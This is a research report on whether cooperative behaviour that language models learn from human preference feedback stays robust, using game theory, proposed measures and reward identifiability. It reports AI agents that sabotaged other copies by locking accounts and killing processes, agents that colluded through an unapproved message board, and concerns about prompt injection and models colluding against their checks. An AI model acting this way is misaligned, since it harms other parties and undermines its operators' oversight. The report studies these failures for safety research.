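# Robustness of Cooperative Behaviour Learned from Human Preference Feedback

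## Background: human preference feedback and the problem of cooperation

Human preference feedback is a method of training language models. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of this. Many of them also cooperate in situations where acting selfishly would gain them more. They share, keep agreements and pass up chances to take advantage of others. It is much less clear whether they would keep cooperating if the situation changed or someone tried to exploit them, and which changes to the training would help.

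Cooperation here means behaviour that benefits several parties at some cost or risk to the agent, which is different from obeying or pleasing a user. Suppose a firm uses a language model to buy its office supplies. During training, people compared pairs of replies to users and mostly picked the more polite and accommodating one. The model now negotiates by message with a supplier's agent built by another company. Its training might lead it to deal fairly, so that both firms get a decent price and trade again next month. It might instead lead the model to give way habitually, which the supplier's agent can exploit, or to bargain ruthlessly in polite language. The ratings are equally consistent with all three outcomes, because the raters never saw a negotiation.

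Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace, with no human intervention once the bargaining began. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In parallel runs, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less, where the median price was 12 dollars. The people with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06.

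These were colleagues trading bric-a-brac in a friendly market, so the price gaps are weak evidence about commerce in general. The fairness scores matter more here, because people who cannot tell a good bargain from a poor one made on their behalf will have trouble teaching a model the difference through ratings. Telling the agent how to behave did not obviously solve this problem. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, the choice of model, and hence of training, again made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did.

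### From pretraining to preference optimisation

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a negotiation as a generous partner or as a swindler, because the text contains both. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base model to reproduce answers that people have written or selected, which produces the SFT model.

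The next step is to collect preference judgements. The SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Comparing two answers takes less work than writing one, and people can often judge an answer they could not have written. Increasingly, developers use another model instead of a person to make the comparison.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly a human judge would rate an answer. The usual link between ratings and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_A$ to answer $y_B$ is then

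$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing.

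The last step trains the language model, written $\pi$, to score well while staying close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities for its answers diverge from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was fitted on. Without the penalty, optimisation tends to find strange text that scores well but that no person would have liked.

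The objective has an exact solution, in which the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model opens a negotiation with a fair offer 10% of the time and a greedy one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the fair offer one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a fair offer rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and its share goes from 10% to about 45%. Halving $\beta$ raises the share to about 86%. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Real optimisers only approximate this solution, but preference training still works by reweighting tendencies the model already has from earlier training.

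Two later methods change this last stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ serves as the reward. It then trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs to raise this quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In standard DPO, the model generates no new answers during training.

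Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, still uses a reward but applies it differently in training. The model writes a batch of answers to one prompt, and training makes answers that score above the batch average more likely and those that score below it less likely. This removes the need for another network to estimate the average answer's score. The reward can come from a reward model or an automatic check. "Group" refers to the batch of answers, not a group of agents.

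All of these formulas include a prompt, an answer and a score, but no separate term for the other party to a negotiation. That party's interests count only as far as the score reflects them, which is one reason why comparisons of single answers may teach little about cooperation.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Game theorists study cooperation with small games that strip the conflict down to numbers. The central kind is the social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect (the selfish action), with these payoffs, agent A's first:

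| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so two agents who each reason correctly about their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

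Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting. "Greed" is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. "Fear" is the loss it avoids by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. A game is a social dilemma if at least one of the two is positive and mutual cooperation beats three alternatives: mutual defection, being the lone cooperator, and taking turns at exploiting each other (3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The stag hunt, where cooperating is best as long as the other side does too, has only fear, so a believable reassurance may be enough to secure cooperation. Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and mutual defection is the crash, has only greed. An agent that cooperates in one of these games may therefore defect in another, where the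 motives for defecting are different.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. For example, four agents each start with 10 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6, and the four share it equally. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each agent ends up with 16, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But a token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the agent that put it there. If one agent keeps its tokens while the others give all of theirs, it finishes with 22 and they finish with 12. An agent that gives all its tokens while the others give none finishes with 4.

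AI agents already produce failures of this kind. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, agents can have reason to cooperate even without goodwill. Suppose that after each round the agents meet again with probability $\delta$, and that B cooperates until A first defects and then always defects. If A always cooperates, its expected total payoff is $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. If A defects from the start, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good for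 A when $\delta \geq 1/2$, which means the expected number of rounds is at least two.

This works only if B responds to what A does. Against a partner that always cooperates, A earns 5 in every round by defecting. The end of the game also has to stay uncertain. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat is also less targeted in a public goods game, because an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors along with the free rider.

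Real agents also do not reliably achieve the gains that repetition offers. When Anthropic had its agents play an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, and their total rewards collapsed. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to act the same way in similar circumstances, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too.

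### Changed situations and hostile partners

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The purchasing agent went through such a shift when it moved from chatting with users to bargaining with a machine. A subtler case would be a model that splits money evenly when a prompt describes a single division between two people, but hoards in the third week of sharing a computing budget with other agents. Both situations pose the same dilemma, but the second has a longer history, a different resource and different partners.

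Cooperation can fail when only the partner changes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing large-scale suffering, describes experiments with LOLA, a learning algorithm that takes account of how the other player learns. The agents played a repeated game in which two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Agents from the same training run coordinated well, while agents from different runs often reached outcomes that were worse for both than another available outcome. This did not happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, presumably because that game has one obvious cooperative outcome and the concert game has two, so separately trained agents can settle on different ones. The agents were not language models, but the experiment suggests that good results in self-play, where a model is trained or tested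 against copies of itself, may not carry over to interactions with an agent from another company.

Adversarial pressure occurs when someone chooses the inputs, partners or feedback to make the model behave badly. One sale in Project Deal shows how easily this could happen. A seller's agent asked 75 dollars for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they split the difference at 65. Between well-meaning parties, that is a quick and decent way to settle. But a seller who knew that the buyer's agent always met it halfway could open at 115 and get 85, more than the original asking price. The buyer's agent would behave the same way in both cases, but only the second seller would be exploiting it. Anthropic did not make its market especially adversarial, and it expects that agents in real commerce may also face prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into the text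 an agent reads to make it take actions its user never wanted.

An agent can also fail its own user when its partner isn't hostile. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated negotiations between buyer and seller agents, lists among the dangers that a buyer agent ignores its user's budget and completes a purchase the user cannot afford. The seller may benefit, but spending a user's money against their instructions is hardly cooperation. Users may prefer an agent that errs the other way and favours them too much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course on the subject, supposes that most people and companies would choose an assistant that looks after their own interests over one that always puts the common good first. Training for cooperation therefore has to produce agents that somebody would be willing to deploy.

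### Where the question came from

Two research agendas published in 2020 drew attention to cooperation between AI systems. One, which Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in January, concerns conflict between systems powerful enough to change the world as the industrial revolution did. Much of it deals with threats, bargaining and credible commitments, but one section, on "humans in the loop", covers systems that get their objectives from people, whether by maximising approval scores, imitating a demonstrator, or inferring a reward function and maximising that. RLHF grew out of the last of these approaches. When systems learn from people in these ways, Clifton writes, human responses "will determine the outcomes of opportunities for cooperation and conflict."

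Clifton mostly lists things nobody had yet measured, rather than making a case for training cooperation through human feedback. Clifton calls for experiments on when people believe a machine's commitments, how much the size of the stakes affects their behaviour towards machines, and how deeply they think a computer reasons. The ultimatum game shows why theory alone is not enough. One person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People regularly reject unfair offers at their own expense. A model that learns from human approval might pick up this taste for punishment along with human generosity. As a modest practical step for training, Clifton suggests that a manual for human overseers could include advice on bargaining and deflecting threats.

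*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December 2020, with a wider and more hopeful scope. It covered tools that help people cooperate with one another, such as translation and reputation systems, and stressed that AI agents need the competence to cooperate with both humans and machines. In a later account of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that a competent system might still lack the motivation to use good bargaining methods. It aimed to find motivations to avoid disastrous conflict that would persist even in a system whose other goals had gone wrong. Its ideas included adversarial training, which would deliberately search for failures of cooperation, and better demonstrations of cooperative behaviour.

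In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argued that making each language model safe would not make a group of them safe. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that does the best it can for itself without allowing for others' strategies can leave everyone, including itself, worse off. Language models also get a great deal of pretraining and comparatively little fine-tuning, and experience with other agents was likely to be a small part of their training. When interacting with other agents, they would therefore fall back on whatever they had learned about helpfulness, selfishness or spite from the pretraining text. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues also doubted that remedies from older research on multi-agent learning would transfer easily, since language models have no explicit objective function, show many human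 biases, and are too large for methods that need huge numbers of trial games.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes the more general point that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous properties that no member has.

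In one experiment with no designated adversary, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to migrate one piece of software, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested came to treat the other copies as deliberate saboteurs and began to sabotage them in turn, locking accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. General ability does not explain the difference well, because the Mythos models often locked the others out first and agreed to a truce afterwards. The experiment also does not isolate preference training as the cause, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways rather than the same model before and after each stage of its training.

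## What it means for cooperation to be robust

Helpfulness, obedience, politeness and harmlessness often accompany cooperation in a chat assistant, but an agent can have any of them without cooperating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user very well but leaves no tables for other diners, and if every assistant did the same, a reservation would be little indication that anyone planned to come.

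Obedience can lead to the same kind of failure. If a firm orders its purchasing agent to take delivery on credit and then dispute the invoice, an obedient agent does so at the supplier's expense. It might also be polite, thanking the supplier in every message while withholding the money, whereas a curt agent might pay on time.

An agent can be harmless without being cooperative, although the two are harder to separate because a harmless agent at least does no damage. An agent that keeps all its tokens in a public goods game insults nobody and breaks no rule, but it still benefits from what the others contribute. Cooperation may also require an agent to penalise a partner that cheats. One principle that Anthropic used to train its Claude models in 2022, which the Cooperative AI Foundation reproduces in its course, asked for responses that were above all "wise, peaceful, and ethical." A judge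 who applied that principle to single replies might well mark down an agent for retaliating.

Robust cooperation also differs from altruism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, seeks tendencies that produce mutual benefit even when some of the other agents are exploiters. A pure altruist would not meet that standard. A cooperative move is not always evidence of a cooperative tendency. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli warns that a model may cooperate only because it is bad at strategy, which could give false reassurance about more capable models.

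### Four strategies over ten rounds

Four simple strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma show what robustness involves. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, discusses the last three:

- Always cooperate, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move.
- Generous tit-for-tat: do the same, but let some of the other player's defections go unpunished. Here the player forgives each defection with probability one third.
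- Permanent retaliation, also known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player first defects, then defect for the rest of the game.

The payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) are those of the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier. Against a partner that defects in all ten rounds, a player that always cooperates earns 0 and the defector earns 50. A tit-for-tat player loses the first round 0 to 5 and then defects nine times, for a final score of 9 to 14. A permanent retaliator makes the same ten moves, so its score is the same. The generous player forgives three of the nine later defections on average, for an expected score of 6 to 26.

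Generosity stops looking like a weakness once players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate for two rounds, and then A defects by accident in the third. The table compares what follows with the result of the same accident between two permanent retaliators. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
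| Tit-for-tat, A | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | 26 |
| Tit-for-tat, B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | 26 |
| Permanent retaliation, A | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | 17 |
| Permanent retaliation, B | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | 17 |

Without the accident, each player would have earned 30. After the single defection, the tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until the game ends. The permanent retaliators do worse, because B defects in response to the accident, A defects in response to B, and neither cooperates again. If every move carries even a very small risk of error, two tit-for-tat players in a long enough game average 2.25 points a round, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two players choosing at random would average the same.

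Generous tit-for-tat stops the echo, since each defection has one chance in three of going unanswered. The figure of one third comes from a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Molander, for the most forgiveness a player can afford:

$$q^{*} = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\} = \min\left\{1-\frac{2}{3},\; \frac{2}{4}\right\} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Here $T = 5$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R = 3$ for mutual cooperation, $P = 1$ for mutual defection and $S = 0$ for cooperating alone. The encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula gives a third. The first term covers a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating. It gains 2 points immediately, then loses 3 points in the next round unless the generous player forgives it. The expected loss is $3(1-q)$, which is more than 2 only if $q$ is below one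 third. The second term covers a partner that never cooperates. It averages $1 + 4q$ points a round, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if $q$ is below one half.

Permanent retaliation did poorly in Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which game theorists and hobbyists submitted strategies to play one another. It came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worst of the 39 entries that never defected first. Many opposing strategies defected occasionally to test the response, with no advance information about how severe it would be. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, although it can never outscore its partner in a game, but it came only 14th of 50 in a later tournament with nearly the same rules. A strategy's rank depends heavily on which other strategies are entered, so measuring particular properties of an agent is more useful than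 asking which strategy wins.

### Persistence, exploitability and recovery

In the rest of this report, cooperation is robust when it persists in new situations, is hard for other parties to exploit, and recovers after an error. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

For persistence, let $c$ be the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative when its partner cooperates. Then

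$$\text{persistence} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{familiar}}}.$$

A model that cooperates 90% of the time in situations like those it trained on, and 60% of the time when the same dilemma involves shared computing time, has a persistence of 0.67 (60/90). The partner must behave the same way in both tests, because otherwise an agent that sensibly stops cooperating with a cheat would appear to have lost its tendency to cooperate. The original rate should be reported with the ratio, because a model that cooperates only 10% of the time in both tests has a persistence of 1.

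The four strategies persist automatically because somebody has already labelled the moves "cooperate" and "defect". A language model has to recognise the dilemma first. Tilli notes that incidental changes in wording strongly affect current models, that the classic games probably appear in their training data, and that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. A high rate of cooperation in a textbook prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a contract negotiation.

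Exploitability compares the most that any partner could earn against the agent with what a copy of the agent would earn. If $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the payoff to a partner that uses strategy $\sigma$ against agent $\pi$, then

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - u(\pi, \pi).$$

Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates has an exploitability of 50 − 30 = 20. A partner does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 32 points, so tit-for-tat has an exploitability of 2. Permanent retaliation and generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness at one third also have an exploitability of 2. However, exploitability measures only the partner's gain. A partner that always defects earns less against generous tit-for-tat than a cooperator would, but it still leaves the generous player with a lower score than a tit-for-tat player would get.

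Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, extended the measure to groups and tried it on language models. They changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that seven countries earn points each year for territory they hold beyond what they need to support their armies. Everybody does well if everybody disarms, but disarmed countries are easy to invade. Their measure looks for the coalition $C$ whose least successful member gains most by exploiting the rest:

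$$E = \max_{C}\, \min_{i \in C} \big(u_i(\text{members of } C \text{ exploit}) - u_i(\text{nobody exploits})\big).$$

The best possible attack can't be computed in a game as large as Welfare Diplomacy, so the researchers designed an exploiter themselves. It began by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agents. Once the other countries had ten or fewer military units between them, or after three in-game years, it switched to a strategy of conquest that an earlier project had trained by reinforcement learning. Near the end it disarmed again to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the rest. GPT-4 agents had achieved the highest welfare when they played only copies of themselves, but they kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began. Although those models are now several generations old, the experiment still shows why good results in self-play are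 not evidence of low exploitability.

Measured exploitability also depends heavily on the attacker. Mukobi and colleagues first prompted language models to act as exploiters, which worked much less well than the conquest strategy. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right attack. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* distinguishes properties that a tester can observe in one agent alone from those that appear only in relation to other agents, and exploitability is of the second kind.

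Recovery can be measured by introducing a single accidental defection and counting what happens afterwards:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rounds of mutual cooperation after the error}}{\text{all rounds after the error}}.$$

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses two related measures. The first, forgivingness, is the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation, which corresponds to $q$ above. The second is the number of rounds a player takes to recover after its opponent switches strategy. This differs from forgivingness because a player should change its response lastingly when its partner has really changed, but not when its partner has only slipped.

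The next table applies the formulas to the ten-round game. The recovery figures are for two players using the same strategy, with the accident in round three as before. Figures for the generous versions are averages.

| Strategy | Score against a constant defector | Exploitability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 to 50 | 20 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 to 14 | 2 | 0% |
| Generous, forgives one third | 6 to 26 | 2 | 73% |
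| Generous, forgives one half | 4.5 to 32 | 4 | 86% |
| Permanent retaliation | 9 to 14 | 2 | 0% |

Raising forgiveness from a third to a half restores cooperation sooner, but it doubles exploitability, because a partner can now profit by defecting before the last round. An agent that always defects has an exploitability of zero but never cooperates. A milder precaution, playing tit-for-tat but starting with a defection, saves one point against a constant defector. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, it sets off the same echo as an accidental defection, starting in the first round, and both players end up with 25 points instead of 30.

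Making cooperation persist in new settings can similarly conflict with making it hard to exploit. An agent trained on hundreds of kinds of negotiation could learn to meet the seller halfway, as the bike buyer does, and keep doing so in new markets, where sellers could exploit the habit just as easily. If developers instead train an agent to be wary of unusual offers, it may treat an honest supplier from an unfamiliar industry as a cheat.

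Contrite tit-for-tat, another variant Axelrod describes, can avoid these conflicts. A player using it does not retaliate when its partner punishes it for its own accidental defection. In the example, A would accept B's punishment in round four and both would cooperate from round five, earning 29 each. Recovery rises to 86% without any extra leniency towards deliberate defectors. However, A has to know it made a mistake. If B misreads a cooperative move as a defection, neither player knows that a mistake has occurred.

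### Final rounds, threats and collusion

Tit-for-tat's exploitability of 2 comes entirely from the last round, when the partner can defect without consequences. Should a robust agent defect there too? If it cooperates in a known final round, it loses 1 or 2 points, depending on the partner's move, and that partner has no later chance to reciprocate. But many ordinary transactions also have a final round. For example, a buyer who has paid for a car depends on the seller to hand over the title. An agent that cheated whenever it had the last move would need a court or an escrow service to back each transaction.

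In long games of known length, people usually cooperate until the last few rounds rather than reasoning all the way back from the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kreps and others showing that this can be rational if a player thinks its partner might be playing tit-for-tat. It therefore seems too strict to call cooperation fragile because it stops in the final round. But a tester should report the final round separately, since an agent that cheats only in the last round of every ten-round game would still have a cooperation rate of 90%.

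Threats make it harder to say what counts as cooperation. Suppose an ordinary deal gives a buyer and a supplier 3 points each. The supplier's agent threatens to publish the buyer's confidential orders unless it gets a price that leaves the buyer with 1 point and the supplier with 5. If it carries out the threat, both get 0. Giving in leaves both sides better off than that, and an evaluator who counted completed deals would record a success. But the buyer has lost 2 points to extortion compared with the ordinary deal. The ordinary deal is the right baseline for judging robustness, because an agent known to give in makes threats profitable.

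An agent can do worse by refusing threats than by yielding to them. If an agent that yields receives a threat every time, it scores 1 point per deal. An agent that always refuses scores 3 when no threat comes and 0 when the other side carries one out. It does better than the yielding agent only if the other side carries out threats in fewer than two thirds of its deals. Some researchers hope to make refusal less harmful with surrogate goals, which would redirect threats towards something the agent's user does not really care about.

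Praising tit-for-tat is consistent with condemning threats. Both make harm conditional on the partner's behaviour, but a tit-for-tat player asks the partner to cooperate and cooperates in return, while an extortionist demands more than it would get from a fair deal. Hammond and colleagues make a related point about commitments, which an agent can use either to threaten others or to protect itself from threats.

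The most serious problem with the three measures is that colluding sellers could score well on all of them. Two sellers that keep prices high together are cooperating, judged by their own payoffs. Their arrangement is robust if it survives a change of market, if each punishes the other for undercutting, and if they return to high prices after a misunderstanding. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms became common from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up at drivers' expense. Agents can reach such an outcome without exchanging messages or having anything that could sensibly be called an intention to collude.

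Whether an arrangement harms people outside it, such as the drivers, is a separate question from whether the people responsible for the agents want them to cooperate. The owners of two petrol stations might welcome a cartel, but their approval would not make it acceptable. Agents may also coordinate against their own operators' wishes, as in the incident described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), where OpenAI agents worked together through a message board that nobody had approved. Several safety methods also depend on one model checking or arguing against another, and a model that readily cooperates with other models could be a poor check on them.

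Any test of robust cooperation must therefore state in advance whose interests count and who may authorise the cooperation. Mukobi and colleagues left a measurable distinction between cooperation and collusion to future work. Including the payoffs of affected outsiders would partly address this. If two sellers gain 2 points each and their customers lose 6 in total, the combined payoff falls by 2. But payoffs alone would not reveal agents that defy their operators without harming anyone else, so the test would also need a record of what the operators permitted.

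### Cooperation for its own sake or as a strategy

A deeper disagreement is about why an agent should cooperate at all. On the strategic view, developers should aim for agents that cooperate because it serves their own interests, and should set up conditions in which it does. The best argument for this view is that it requires little of the other party. A repeated game can support cooperation, as Axelrod puts it, "even among egoists," and nobody has to verify the motives of another company's agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that changing every agent's objectives is unlikely to work when independent, self-interested firms build the agents. Research on mechanisms avoids that difficulty. For example, Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing arrangements meant to make cooperation rational for language-model agents.

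Unconditional cooperation can also harm others besides the agent that practises it. In evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread, tit-for-tat players can drive out defectors and make the population safe for players that always cooperate. Defectors can then easily exploit those players if they return. Similarly, a firm that deploys an agent that always forgives may be subsidising the people who exploit it. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that such an agent would be deployed much.

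The case for valuing cooperation itself starts with situations where people have no strategic reason to cooperate. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second doesn't expect the first to return the favour, so both work alone and lose part of the harvest. Both would be better off if the second farmer knew that the first would keep his word for its own sake.

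The philosopher Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" shows a less obvious gap. This agent cooperates only if doing so affects whether its partner cooperates. It cooperates with copies of itself and defects against defectors, but it also defects against unconditional cooperators, because they would have cooperated anyway. Such an agent would have no reason to treat people fairly if they could not retaliate or did not notice that they were getting a bad deal. Participants with the weaker model in Anthropic's office market were in roughly that position.

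Tilli distinguishes an agent that follows norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them from one whose compliance does not depend on such calculations. A strategic agent has less reason to cooperate as it gets better at hiding its defections, even if its goals have not changed. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people and institutions will remain able to catch and punish capable agents. Training has less to achieve on the strategic view if they will, but otherwise the agent needs some disposition to cooperate even when incentives fail.

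An agent can value cooperation and still refuse to be exploited. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed "constrained maximisation," in which a player cooperates whenever its partner would do so in return, and defects otherwise. Unlike Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, a constrained maximiser does not exploit unconditional cooperators. Each player must be able to tell what the other is disposed to do, which people can only partly do. Software might be easier to inspect, though a language model's dispositions are not obvious from its weights. An agent that valued cooperating with other AI agents as such might readily collude with them at others' expense, so it would also need to care about fair outcomes for everyone affected.

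This combination is an attractive goal for training, and training could reward conditional cooperation directly, but the combination is hard to recognise from behaviour. A constrained maximiser and a selfish tit-for-tat player may behave identically for nine rounds of a friendly negotiation. Someone comparing transcripts could tell them apart only where defecting would benefit the player and nobody could punish it.

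## What preference comparisons can teach about cooperation

A constrained maximiser is hard to tell from a selfish tit-for-tat player, and this affects training as well as testing. If two strategies behave alike in everything the judges see, the judges cannot favour one over the other.

### Why the ratings leave the strategy open

The argument that ordinary preference feedback leaves cooperation undetermined has four steps:

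1. Judges compare single answers to a prompt, not whole interactions.
2. They usually judge from the user's side and know little about what an answer costs or gives anybody else.
3. They do not see how the other party responds, and the prompts seldom include a partner that has already cheated.
4. Strategies that differ only in how they treat a cheat therefore give the same answers to the rated prompts, and the ratings cannot tell them apart.

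Steps 1 to 3 describe common practice, which developers could change. Step 4 is arithmetic, given the Bradley–Terry formula that links reward scores to judges' choices. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let $x$ be the history of play so far, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the reward for cooperating next minus the reward for defecting next. A judge then prefers the cooperative move with probability $\sigma(\Delta(x))$. One candidate reward favours always cooperating and another favours tit-for-tat:

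$$\Delta_{\text{always}}(x) = 2 \;\text{ for every history}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{TFT}}(x) = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the partner has just defected,} \\ \;\;\,2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose judges rate 100 histories in which the partner has always cooperated, and they prefer the cooperative move in 88 of them. The likelihood of those choices is the same under both rewards:

$$L_{\text{always}} = L_{\text{TFT}} = \sigma(2)^{88}\,\big(1-\sigma(2)\big)^{12}.$$

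Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, hardly any reward could fit the data better. A million more histories of the same kind would not break the tie, and neither would changing the gap after a defection to zero or to fifty points in either direction, because the likelihood does not depend on that gap.

If we now add ten histories in which the partner has just defected, and the judges prefer to defect in return in eight of them, the tit-for-tat reward makes those ten choices more probable by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. A handful of comparisons is enough to tell the rewards apart once they cover a situation where the rewards favour different choices.

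The missing property is identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of its preferences would reveal a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A developer can pay for more ratings, but an exhaustive set would also have to cover situations nobody thought to include. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) add, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same outcome. Here the candidates lead to very different outcomes as soon as the partner defects.

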